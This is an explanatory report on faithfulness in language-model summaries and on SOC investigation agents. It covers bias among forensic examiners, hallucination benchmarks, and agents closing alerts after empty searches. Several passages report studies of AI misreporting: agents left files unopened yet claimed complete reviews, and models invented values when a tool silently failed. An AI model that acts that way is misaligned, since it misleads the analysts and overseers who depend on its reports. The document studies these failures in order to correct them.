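### Do trained investigators do the same?

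Apart from the forecasters, the people in these experiments were students, mock jurors or members of jury pools. Security analysts' training and experience might protect them. The closest evidence comes from an experiment published in 2021 by Nina Sunde, a researcher at the Norwegian Police University College, and Itiel Dror, who studies bias in experts. They recruited digital forensics examiners, who recover and interpret evidence from computers and other devices. Of the 65 who agreed to take part, 53 finished, Sunde said in Forensic Focus' *Researcher Nina Sunde on Reducing Bias in Digital Forensic Analysis*.

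Bastian's *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* describes a study in which examiners from eight countries, each working alone, analysed the same file of evidence from a work computer after a leak of confidential information. The examiners received different background stories. One group learned that the suspect had confessed. Another learned that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, a weaker hint of guilt. A third received information pointing to innocence, and a control group received only the description of the leak.

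Sunde and Dror chose 11 traces on the disk, such as emails, documents and chats, and counted how many each examiner reported. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that the innocence group found the fewest and the wage-dispute group the most, while the confession group found about as many as the control group. Oddly, the wage dispute had more effect than the confession, though it was the weaker hint. Perhaps examiners who know of a confession see less need to keep searching. None of the traces was complex, but nobody found all 11, and about a quarter of the examiners found four or fewer.

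Examiners who had read the same background story didn't agree well either. Sunde and Dror used a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and anything below 0.667 counts as inadequate. Agreement on which traces were present was highest in the confession group, at 0.51, and the innocence group, at 0.44. Agreement was also low on what the traces meant and on the conclusions. Much of the variation between examiners therefore came from something other than the story, and removing the story would not have made their findings consistent. The study had 53 people in four groups, about 13 in each, so the exact differences between groups are uncertain.

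If security analysts respond in the same way, a narrative could affect which records they find as well as how they interpret them. An analyst who has just read that the file server was untouched has less reason to search it. If they search it only briefly and find nothing, the result seems to confirm the narrative.

Other trained groups can be influenced. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. In *The Making of an Expert Detective*, Fahsing found that even extensively trained detectives leaned towards hypotheses of crime and guilt. *The Forensic Confirmation Bias* describes a mock crime scene where people who believed they were dealing with a murder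 secured the most traces. Experts showed no sign of doing better than students.

Expertise may help with one of the jurors' weaknesses. Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges deciding two of the cases the mock jurors had heard. The judges also built stories, but they spent much more time than the jurors on the credibility of witnesses and on the links from evidence to conclusion. This is only a promising sign, because the study included just four judges.

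Some people in forensic science argue that context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply from Bill Thompson, who used a model to show that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly when irrelevant information lowers the amount of evidence an examiner needs before declaring a match. His argument is convincing for information that is clearly irrelevant, such as photographs of a victim's injuries when the task is to compare two fingerprints. In a SOC, though, a hotel booking or a backup schedule can explain a suspicious record. Sunde is also cautious about withholding context, because it isn't always clear in advance what is irrelevant to a digital examination.

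### What stories are good for

A story can help an analyst make sense of several hundred timestamped events by showing how one might have led to another. Pennington and Hastie describe the same thing in medicine, where a doctor compares the known course of a disease with the order in which symptoms appeared and how they changed, which a plain list of symptoms would leave out.

Building a story can also expose gaps in the evidence, though this helps the person who builds the story more than the person who reads it. An analyst writing the story of the constructed incident from its six records would get stuck between the email and the sign-in and have to ask how anyone got the password. The model's narrative covers that gap with a confident sentence, so its reader has less reason to ask.

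Some incidents suit stories better than others. Pennington and Hastie (in Klein) describe research in which novices explained the economy through the goals of the people in it, as they would follow a story. This worked badly because an economy has too many goals and interactions. A neat story with one culprit is more likely to mislead about an outage that grows out of several interacting faults than about an intrusion, because an intruder usually has a goal and the faults have none.

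The Dutch legal psychologists Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag proposed in 1993 that a court should accept a good story only if it is also anchored. In their theory of anchored narratives, evidence supports a claim through a general rule that people accept as usually true, such as "witnesses seldom lie about what they saw". Such rules have exceptions, so the court has to consider whether the case is an exception. The claim that an attacker signed in at 09:40 relies on the rule that employees seldom sign in from unfamiliar addresses. Travel is an obvious exception, and the hotel booking suggests it applies here.

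Floris Bex, a researcher in law and artificial intelligence, later combined stories and arguments in a single formal theory. A story explains the evidence through causes and effects, while arguments from individual pieces of evidence support or attack events in the story and the links between them. An investigator can then compare rival stories by how much of the evidence each explains, how much contradicts it, and how many of its events have no supporting evidence.

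Instead of being phished, the employee may have signed in from her hotel while the company's backup software ran PowerShell and sent the 40 MB. Unlike the phishing story, this explains the booking, and the email could have been a failed attempt. But no record mentions backup software, so this story also includes an unsupported event. Comparing the two stories shows where each lacks evidence, but doesn't settle which is true.

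Intelligence analysts compare explanations similarly, using a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Keeping the alternatives in mind may not be enough. Many examiners in Sunde and Dror's experiment said they had used hypotheses to stay objective, but the results still showed bias. Sunde told Forensic Focus that the vast majority had used them only in their heads. She recommends a structured approach in which examiners document their hypotheses and the evidence relevant to each, so that others can check the reasoning.

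## Faithfulness in summaries of many documents

A persuasive story would do little harm if language models wrote only what the records contain. A text is faithful if it agrees with the sources its writer worked from, whether or not it is true. In the constructed incident, "PowerShell ran at 10:05" is faithful to its record even if the laptop's clock was wrong, while "The file server was untouched" is unfaithful even if it is true.

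A faithful summary can also be incomplete. The four recorded facts in the phishing narrative are faithful, but they leave out the hotel booking. Good writing doesn't indicate faithfulness either. Researchers have often scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. According to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026), Maynez and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can score well on ROUGE and still produce unfaithful summaries.

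### Contradictions, additions and the cases between them

Researchers commonly divide unfaithful statements into intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, and extrinsic errors, which add something to it. "The laptop sent 400 MB" would be intrinsic, because the firewall recorded 40 MB. "The email stole her password" is extrinsic.

It is often unclear whether an addition counts as an error. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a news article said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, and a model wrote that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Someone who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket would call this a paraphrase, but other readers would find nothing in the article about winning the Masters. Earlier test sets seldom specified how much outside knowledge annotators could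 use, so annotators gave such sentences different labels.

Ding and colleagues define each label by what the source document *D* implies about a sentence *s*, alone or together with outside knowledge *E*. Knowledge of the language doesn't count as outside knowledge. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the constructed incident.

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | *D* implies *s*, and each event, relation and state in *s* has an equivalent in *D* | PowerShell ran on the laptop at 10:05. |
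| Implicitly-Supported | *D* implies *s* but doesn't spell all of it out | The sign-in came 38 minutes after the email. |
| Out-Dependent | *D* alone doesn't imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do | A program built into Windows ran on the laptop. |
| Fabricated | *D* doesn't contradict *s*, and even *D* and *E* together don't imply it | The email stole her password. |
| Contradicting | *D* implies that *s* is false | The laptop sent 400 MB. |
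| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different labels | The laptop sent data after running PowerShell at 10:12. |

(The last sentence is right if 10:12 is the time of the transfer and wrong if it is the time PowerShell ran.)

Two graduate students applied these labels to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, mostly of news passages. They had to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent label. They labeled 74% of the sentences faithful, 15% unfaithful and 9% Out-Dependent. Most of the unfaithful sentences were fabrications rather than contradictions. Fabrications are harder for an analyst to check, because one record can expose a contradiction, but the analyst has to search all the records to establish that none supports a fabrication.

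The definitions require a claim to be implied, which is stricter than requiring it to be supported. The outside knowledge that phishing emails often steal passwords makes the claim about the employee's password somewhat more probable but doesn't imply it, so the label is still Fabricated. A claim that the records make 90% probable gets the same label if the writer states it as fact. Incident narratives consist largely of such inferences, so a SOC that adopted the scheme would need its writers to say "probably" and a separate way to check whether the word was justified.

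Ding and colleagues also let a summary state the contents of a quotation as fact if the quotation has a clear source. This works for most news, but an alert is a tool's claim about what happened. Under the same rule, a model could turn an alert named "credential theft" into "an attacker stole credentials", and the summary would count as faithful even if the alert is false.

### What changes with many sources

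A summary of one document can be checked against that document, but a summary of many has to combine sources that repeat each other, cover the events unevenly and may conflict. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) studied this in *From Single to Multi*, using five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Their headline figure, that up to 75% of a summary's content was hallucinated, is easy to misread.

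Belem and colleagues used two existing collections of artificial documents, one of news articles and one of conversations. The collections' makers had written the documents around a known list of "insights", or units of information. Belem and colleagues grouped the documents into sets of two to ten and asked each model to list, in bullet points, everything a set contained on a given subtopic. Another model, GPT-4o mini, compared the bullets with the known insights. A bullet counted as hallucinated if it matched none of the insights on that subtopic.

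On average, 20% to 45% of bullets failed in news summaries and 52% to 75% in conversation summaries, depending on the model and the number of documents. A bullet could fail by being off topic, repetitive or too general, even if a document supported it. The researchers checked more than 700 bullets by hand, all from summaries of two documents. In the news summaries, fabrications made up at most 9% of any model's errors, while subtle misstatements, such as presenting one person's opinion as a general fact, made up 9% to 37%. The 75% figure therefore reflects the models' failure to follow instructions more than fabrication.

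Accurate but irrelevant details can mislead readers of an incident narrative. If a model lists a real but routine software update among the steps of an attack, readers will tend to think the update was part of the attack.

In a second version of the task, the models had to report only insights that appeared in more than one document, which is roughly how an analyst looks for corroboration. The summaries became shorter, but the average share of wrong bullets rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. More than 70% of the errors in the news summaries were failures to follow instructions, and most of those were insights found in only one document. An analyst who asked such a model for findings that several tools confirmed would have received some that rested on a single record.

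As the number of documents grew from two to ten, the models found a smaller share of the relevant insights, but for most models the share of wrong bullets changed by no more than about five percentage points. A team that measured only wrong statements would have missed the drop in coverage. Three of the five models also drew their errors slightly more often from the last documents in the prompt, so the order in which a SOC's software supplies records could affect what the model gets wrong.

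More sources also bring more people and machines to mix up. Even with a single article about a mixed martial arts title fight, one model in Ding and colleagues' set credited Conor McGregor with his opponent's eighth title defence. A log collection with dozens of similar host names offers many more chances for this mistake. Belem and colleagues didn't count this mistake separately, so their results don't show how much more common it becomes with more sources.

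Apart from the first few bullets, which were often vague opening remarks, later bullets were more likely to be wrong than earlier ones. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to finish with one or two "takeaways" stressing a main point or lesson. A busy manager may read little of an incident report beyond its conclusion.

In the most worrying test for security work, Belem and colleagues asked five models to summarise 250 sets of documents, each on a subtopic that fitted the general theme but that no document discussed. The models were told to answer "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in 79.35% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in up to 44%. Llama 3.1, the most reliable of the five, did so in about 29%. Most of the models failed more often as the number of documents grew. A similar request in the constructed incident would be "summarise the attacker's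 activity on the file server", when the server's logs had stopped arriving. The request implies that there is activity to summarise, and a model that accepts this will write an account that no records support.

Neither collection contained contradictory insights, and each held only one type of document. A SOC's records come in many formats and sometimes conflict, so the results don't transfer directly.

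### How newer models score

Newer models do better, though their scores depend heavily on the test. In Ding and colleagues' set, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 32% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 3%. GPT-5 also had one of the highest shares of sentences that were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, at 16%, which may be because it has more background knowledge to include. The extra background could help an analyst who needs to know what a Windows process does, but it also makes the text harder to check against the logs.

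Vectara, an AI company, publicly ranks models by how often they add or distort facts when summarising. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how the ranking began in 2023 with a specialised detection model. The limits of such detectors led to a second method, FaithJudge, which shows a language model examples of errors that people have marked, then has it judge new summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates of unfaithful responses from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.94%.

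These models are all from 2024 and 2025, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the best models of late 2026 make such errors. They are more useful for showing how much a score depends on what it counts. GPT-5's 6% is a share of sentences, while FaithJudge's rates are shares of whole responses. The summaries in Ding and colleagues' set average about five sentences. If each sentence independently had a 6% chance of being unfaithful, 27% of five-sentence summaries and 71% of twenty-sentence reports would contain at least one unfaithful sentence. Errors probably cluster in some summaries, which would lower both figures, but a long incident report could still easily contain an error when nearly all of its sentences are sound.

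### The worst sentence or the average

Evaluators can score a summary's faithfulness by its worst sentence or by the average of its sentences. A summary with nine faithful sentences and one unfaithful one is unfaithful under the first rule and scores 90% under the second.

The phishing narrative scores zero when graded by its worst sentence. Its average score by sentence is also zero, because each of its four sentences contains an unsupported claim. Its average by claim is 50%, because four of its eight claims restate records. If the model added twelve more correct timestamps, the average by claim would rise to 80%, although the claims about the stolen password and the untouched file server would still be unsupported. The worst-sentence rule is better for deciding whether an analyst can act on a narrative without checking it, but less useful for comparing two drafts, because it gives a draft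 with one invented detail the same score as a draft with ten.

Most test sets officially use the strict rule. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators follow it. They had five fairly small models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and three sizes of Qwen3) score each sentence separately, then checked whether the human label for the whole summary correlated better with the lowest sentence score or with the average. If annotators follow the strict rule and the judges are accurate enough, the lowest score should correlate better. The average did at least as well for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two test sets.

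The researchers also looked for summaries that people had approved but in which each of the five judges flagged at least one sentence. One annotator reviewed up to 25 of these from each test set and decided whether the sentences that all five had flagged were unfaithful.

| Test set | Summaries in the set | Approved summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
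| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The review confirms that approved summaries can contain errors, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many do, because it covers only 78 sentences and the researchers annotated them themselves.

The explanation that people average has weaker support, because the two test sets with the clearest results have the least suitable labels. HaluEval's makers took its "faithful" summaries from a news collection and assumed they were faithful without having anyone judge them, and many of the confirmed errors are leftover website text. AggreFact-Other includes many texts that don't split cleanly into sentences, and the annotator set aside 54% of the sampled units as unclear or as fragments. Some of the labels in the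 AggreFact sets also began as marks on individual errors, which the makers later converted with the strict rule, so any error that survived was missed by an annotator rather than noticed and averaged away.

Inaccurate judges can also produce the same pattern, even if people follow the strict rule, because a single false flag lowers the lowest score to zero but barely changes the average. Zhang and colleagues calculated that on AggreFact-CNN the method can tolerate errors in up to 17.5% of sentences. The judges' estimated error rates were 12% to 16%, but those estimates come from 25 summaries, and the upper ends of their margins of error are 22% to 26%, above the limit.

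A follow-up experiment on individual sentences is more convincing, because people had labelled each sentence directly. The researchers split sentences from two other test sets into about five smaller claims each. All five judges agreed that at least one claim was unsupported in 13.9% of the sentences people had approved in one set and 9.8% in the other. A check of ten of these sentences from each set confirmed real errors in four from the first and five from the second. One sentence described a city's pending proposal to provide land for housing as a settled plan. In another, a model wrote that sales-tax collection had increased by 40%, when it actually stood at 40%.

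In a SOC, a reviewer's approval of a whole paragraph is weak evidence for any particular claim in it, whether reviewers weigh the errors against the correct parts or miss them. The approved sentences with hidden errors were mostly correct. A sentence in an incident narrative can likewise give the right time, host and volume but the wrong reason.

### Grading whole security reports

SOCs can also have a language model grade their reports. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) built such a system, called MESSALA, at Panasonic and describe it in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* They drew up a checklist from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. The practitioners cared most about content, such as a clear conclusion, prioritized next steps, and reasoning that someone else could follow from the evidence to the conclusion. The checklist includes whether the report compares the event with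 normal traffic, examines related alerts from around the same time, and gives a source for its evidence.

MESSALA grades each checklist item in stages. One pass scores the report on the item directly. Another breaks the item into a few specific points to look for in that report. For the item on whether a report explains why an alert was due to normal operations, the points might include whether the report describes the maintenance work concretely and whether the timing of that work fits the traffic. A last step combines the results of both passes into a score from 1 to 5, with comments.

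The researchers compared these scores with experts' scores on 40 real reports and 10 artificial ones. The correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was between 0.60 and 0.66 with three OpenAI models but only 0.38 with the small open model Gemma 3 12B. They then damaged good reports, for example by keeping the conclusion and removing the reasons for it. MESSALA's comments clearly identified the defect in 29 of 44 damaged reports and partly identified it in 9, compared with 16 and 15 for a simpler judge that used only the direct pass. MESSALA costs about four cents and takes a little over three minutes per report, so a SOC could afford to run it on every one.

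This would probably improve the phishing narrative. The judge should detect that the narrative gives no evidence for the stolen password and discusses no innocent explanation for the sign-in. But MESSALA receives only the report and the checklist, not the logs, so it can't check whether the evidence in a report is real. If the model that wrote the narrative added "web logs show that the employee entered her password on the phishing page", the grade would probably rise, even if no such logs existed. The damaged reports didn't test for this, because their defects were missing context, weak reasoning and unclear advice rather than invented facts. All 40 real reports also concluded that the alert was harmless, so the comparison with experts provides little evidence of how well the system grades accounts of real attacks.

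Average scores hide errors here too. A report can do well on a dozen items about structure, impact and next steps but name the wrong machine in one sentence, and an analyst who acts on that sentence will isolate that machine. The ten artificial reports are an extreme case because the incidents they describe never happened. A language model wrote them from descriptions of known attack techniques, and the researchers kept the best ones after automatic scoring and a manual review. One report states that log analysis confirmed the source addresses belonged to an approved vendor. Neither the logs nor the vendor existed, but the report could still be graded on how well it explained its evidence.

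## Missing evidence and conflicting records

A model can introduce unsupported sentences into a narrative by misreading missing evidence, as well as by inventing details. Any of four situations could lead it to write "The file server was untouched".

| What happened | Example | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing. | The server's logs are complete and show no visit. | Access is less likely. How much less depends on what the logs capture. |
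| The search failed. | The query timed out. | Nothing, until someone runs it again. |
| Nobody searched. | The model queried the firewall and stopped there. | Nothing, until someone searches. |
| The source does not exist. | Nobody ever turned on file logging. | Nothing, and searching again won't help. |

The constructed incident looks like the first row, but the SIEM had no logs from that morning to search. The logs may still be on the server's own disk, where an analyst could look for them.

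*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a method for specifying how business AI agents must behave. Software labels each lookup as resolved, empty, failed or stale, and an agent may not treat an empty or failed lookup as "zero" or "false" by default. If the agent lacks evidence it needs, it must say what is missing and either withhold its conclusion or pass the case to a person.

### How much an empty search shows

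Suppose the logs never contain false records, and an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that someone accessed the file server. If nobody did, a search of the logs for access will find nothing. If someone did and the logs capture 90% of accesses, the search will still find nothing 10% of the time. An empty result therefore multiplies the odds of access by 0.1, which lowers the probability to about 9%. If the logs capture only 20% of accesses, an empty result multiplies the odds by 0.8, which lowers the probability to about 44%. If no logs arrived, the search would find nothing either way, so the probability stays at 50%.

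The conclusion also depends on how likely access seemed before the search. An analyst who was 90% sure of access should still consider it 47% likely after finding no trace in the better logs.

Logs capture some kinds of attacker activity more reliably than others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks in *APTInvestBench* and determined which of the attacker's actions the logs could establish. In their main test, a full set of logs could establish 97.3% of the actions, logs from individual computers alone 85.3%, and network logs alone 37.3%. Finding nothing in network logs is therefore weak evidence against many kinds of attack.

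Repeated activity is easier to catch. If an intruder opened ten files and each had an independent 20% chance of being logged, the chance that the logs would miss all ten is about 11%. But logging failures usually aren't independent, since a collector that has stopped would miss every file.

The 50% figure also assumes that the logs stopped for a reason unrelated to any intruder. *SherAgent* (2026), a system for investigating attacks, lists deliberate removal by attackers as a cause of missing logs, along with bad filtering, failed collection and logging that is too coarse. Suppose a server's logs stop on 1% of ordinary mornings and on 5% of mornings when someone has broken in. The stoppage then multiplies the odds of access by 5, raising the probability from 50% to 83%, so a narrative that presents the gap as reassuring misleads the reader.

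Even a complete search covers only what was recorded. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), which describes a system for auditing AI agents' logs, requires every page to be reviewed before the system can certify that something is absent. It adds that scanning all the supplied text doesn't establish that the logs captured every channel. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires the scope of a claim to match the source checked. With working logs, a model could write "The SIEM has no record of access to the file server between 09:00 and 10:30". In the constructed incident, it could write only that the SIEM had received no logs from the server.

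### Searches that go wrong without an error

Models handle a failed search much better when the tool reports the failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for facts it could get only from a tool, such as a server's processor usage, and made the tool return nothing usable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model gave a value without a warning or invented a reason for not giving one. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers. When the tool reported success but returned unusable data, the rate of dishonest answers depended on the type of data and reached 45% for blacked-out values.

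The 45% somewhat overstates the danger because it includes answers that merely repeated the placeholder, which most readers would notice. The result closest to the file server case is an empty response marked as a success, for which the rate was 8%. The overall rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9% when one added sentence required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had worked.

A search can also run without error but use the wrong term. In *SilentProbe* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues searched a commercial directory of people for the job level "vp" and got 28,417 results. Searching for "vice_president" returned no results and no error. They then gave twelve models ordinary tasks using services that behave this way. The models detected the problem in 12% of cases and reported that nothing existed in 41%. Some of the researchers work for Monid, which provided their access to these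 services. An analyst who searches for "fileserver1" when the logs use "FS-01" would also get an empty result with no error. Analysts can check for this by running the same search for something that must be there, such as last night's backup. If that also returns nothing, the search or the logs are broken.

Search results can also mislead when they reach the tool's limit. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes agents that used a search tool limited to five results, received five, and treated them as the complete set.

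Agents also skip sources without mentioning it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve recent models five review jobs, including a security audit, and asked them to report how they had scoped the work. All the files in each job fit in the model's context window. Agents still left files unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 did best but opened every file in only 47 of 100 runs.

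Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything. Such claims can be checked without relying on the agent. Smyth and colleagues compared each report with the recorded tool calls, and a SOC could do the same using a list of the sources it expects every investigation to cover.

### Closing alerts after empty searches

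*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) measured the harm this does when a model decides whether to close an alert. Its test, ALERT-BENCH, replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through a working SIEM. The model received one alert at a time, chose its own searches, and then either dismissed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack.

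The researchers compared five common ways of organising a model's investigation. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with the same search tools.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | The model makes up to three searches and decides. | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Each result guides the next search, up to five. | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations vote. | 54.2% |
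| Self-Refine | The model investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision. | 51.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification | The model investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision. | 70.2% |

(The rates for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other counts in the study.)

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks. The others ran more searches, which gave them more chances to find nothing, and methods dismissed attack alerts more often when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. This is only a correlation, since the alerts with no related records may also have been the hardest. But when Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for the same attack alert, they escalated at similar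 rates, so much of ReAct's disadvantage probably came from ending up with no records more often.

Across the five methods, the models dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18%) were attacks. Attacks made up the same share of the whole test, so the lack of records, as with the file server whose logs never arrived, gave almost no information about whether an alert was an attack. Yet the models nearly always closed the alert when they found no records. This problem is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless, so most of these dismissals were correct.

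Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. With Self-Refine, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In 74 of those 95 reversals, the model had found no new records, so it had only reinterpreted the old ones. Most of the changes turned dismissals into escalations, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. With Chain-of-Verification, the model corrected 25 decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong, and the number of attack alerts it escalated fell from 121 to 67.

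### A higher bar for dismissal

The researchers' remedy, AIDA, splits the work into four roles. A model called the Strategist plans the searches and commits to a decision, with the evidence for it. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and adds each result to a permanent ledger, labeled as records found, no records found or search failed. A second model, the Adversary, receives the decision and the ledger but not the Strategist's reasoning, and checks for contradictions and missing evidence. A third model, the Judge, either decides the case or sends it back for another round of searches. The Judge can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing it.

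On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. This means more work for analysts, but nearly all of the additional escalations were real attacks, and only 12 of AIDA's escalations were false alarms. A perfect system would have escalated 18.0% of alerts.

In a real SOC where one alert in 10,000 came from a true attack, as in the large operation mentioned earlier, the same error rate would produce more than 100 false alarms for every attack.

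The review by the Adversary and Judge doesn't explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly cancelling a false alarm. It never overturned a decision to dismiss a real attack, and with GPT-4.1 it never triggered another round of searches. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The Strategist alone raised five false alarms, compared with one for the full system.

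The improvement must therefore come mostly from how the Strategist works. Its instructions are to try other search terms and time windows when a search finds little, and not to treat a lack of related events as evidence that an alert is harmless. The second instruction is too strong as a general rule, because an empty search of good logs does make an attack less likely, but it suited this test, where empty searches meant almost nothing. The five older methods had no such rule about dismissing alerts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the four roles. A SOC could try the instructions before the roles, since they take almost no effort to add.

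The comparison also uses just one attack scenario. Of its 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of scanning, in which the suspicious web request is often visible in the alert itself. The researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which may have given it an advantage. They ran only AIDA on a second scenario with 337 alerts, where it caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts. For the one it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert. All three models accepted this incomplete evidence.

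### Evidence found and then left out

A narrative can also omit evidence that the model did find. For each of the attacker's actions, *APTInvestBench*, by Wang and colleagues, checks whether the available logs could establish it, whether the agent's searches returned enough records to establish it, and whether the final report cited enough of those records. Across eleven models, the searches returned enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the actions that the logs could establish, and the reports cited enough for only 25.0%.

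Some of that drop comes from incomplete citations rather than errors in the story. Most actions needed at least two records, such as one showing that a file was created and another identifying the program that created it. A report that described the action correctly but cited only one of them would fail. Still, a reader couldn't check such a report from its citations.

The three checks are useful because each failure needs a different remedy. A SOC should collect more logs if the evidence was never available, improve the searches if the agent didn't find it, and fix the report if the agent found it but left it out. In one case, the agent queried a web log that didn't exist in that version of the test and never retrieved the computer's own records, which would have shown which program created a suspicious file. Someone reading only the report couldn't tell whether those records were missing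 or the agent had failed to find them.

### How summaries remove conflict

A summary can lose a conflict between records by averaging them, siding with the majority, or omitting the record that contradicts the rest. For the sign-in to the employee's account, averaging would give "The sign-in was somewhat suspicious", which describes neither an attacker nor an employee at her hotel. Siding with the majority would lead to the conclusion that the sign-in was part of an attack, because the email, the PowerShell process and the transfer all fit an attack and only the booking suggests otherwise. The model in the constructed incident omitted the booking.

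*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, sets a better standard for handling conflicting evidence. The agent should tell the user that the sources disagree rather than silently favour one of them.

Researchers studied this problem before models wrote incident narratives. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested whether summaries of film reviews reflected the critics' overall opinion. They used software to score the tone of each summary and compared the scores with the share of positive reviews. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4's summaries scored 0.81, summaries by the review website's staff scored 0.70, and those by the best older model scored 0.61.

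The models did worse when the evidence changed. DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and removed some of the positive or negative ones. The tone of the summaries generally shifted too little, and GPT-4's score fell to 0.46. Shuffling the reviews often changed the tone when it should have had no effect, though GPT-4 was affected less than most of the other models.

The researchers also tested summaries of medical trials, removing studies so that the combined result should have switched between a significant effect and none. GPT-4's summaries matched the new result only 53% of the time. That figure is rough, because the software that judged the summaries agreed with the statistics only 69% of the time even on summaries written by people. All of these models are now obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the method is still good. A SOC could generate the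 narrative with and without the hotel booking in the prompt and see whether it changes.

DeYoung and colleagues' remedy was to generate several different summaries, choose the one closest to the expected overall result, and produce nothing if none came close. This improved most of the older models considerably, but it requires knowing the right overall result in advance. For film reviews, that result is an average, and critics who disagree about a film can all be reporting their opinions correctly. But if records conflict about whether the employee signed in at 09:40, at least one of them is wrong, and averaging them would not describe what happened.

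### Settling the conflict before writing

Another approach takes the decision about conflicting sources away from the model that writes the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, also worked with film reviews. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked each of seven aspects, such as the plot and the pacing.
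2. A program considers all 128 possible combinations of verdicts on the seven aspects. For each combination, it counts the disagreements with every critic and adds them up.
3. The program keeps the combination with the smallest total. If several tie, it averages them.
4. A language model turns each verdict into a sentence and then combines the sentences into a summary.

The researchers present this as a compromise that avoids simple majority voting, but with yes-or-no verdicts it gives the same result. Suppose 60 critics like a film's plot and 34 don't. Calling the plot good produces 34 disagreements and calling it bad produces 60, so the program calls it good, whatever the critics thought of the film's other aspects. It would do the same if all 94 had liked the plot. The program drops the 34 negative verdicts before the model writes anything, and only an exact tie leaves any trace of a split.

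GPT-4.1 graded the summaries out of 10 on several qualities, including how clearly they expressed disagreement between reviewers. The table compares the method with Fusion-of-N, in which the model reads all the reviews and reconciles them as it writes.

| Model | Fusion-of-N | Belief-level aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
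| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |

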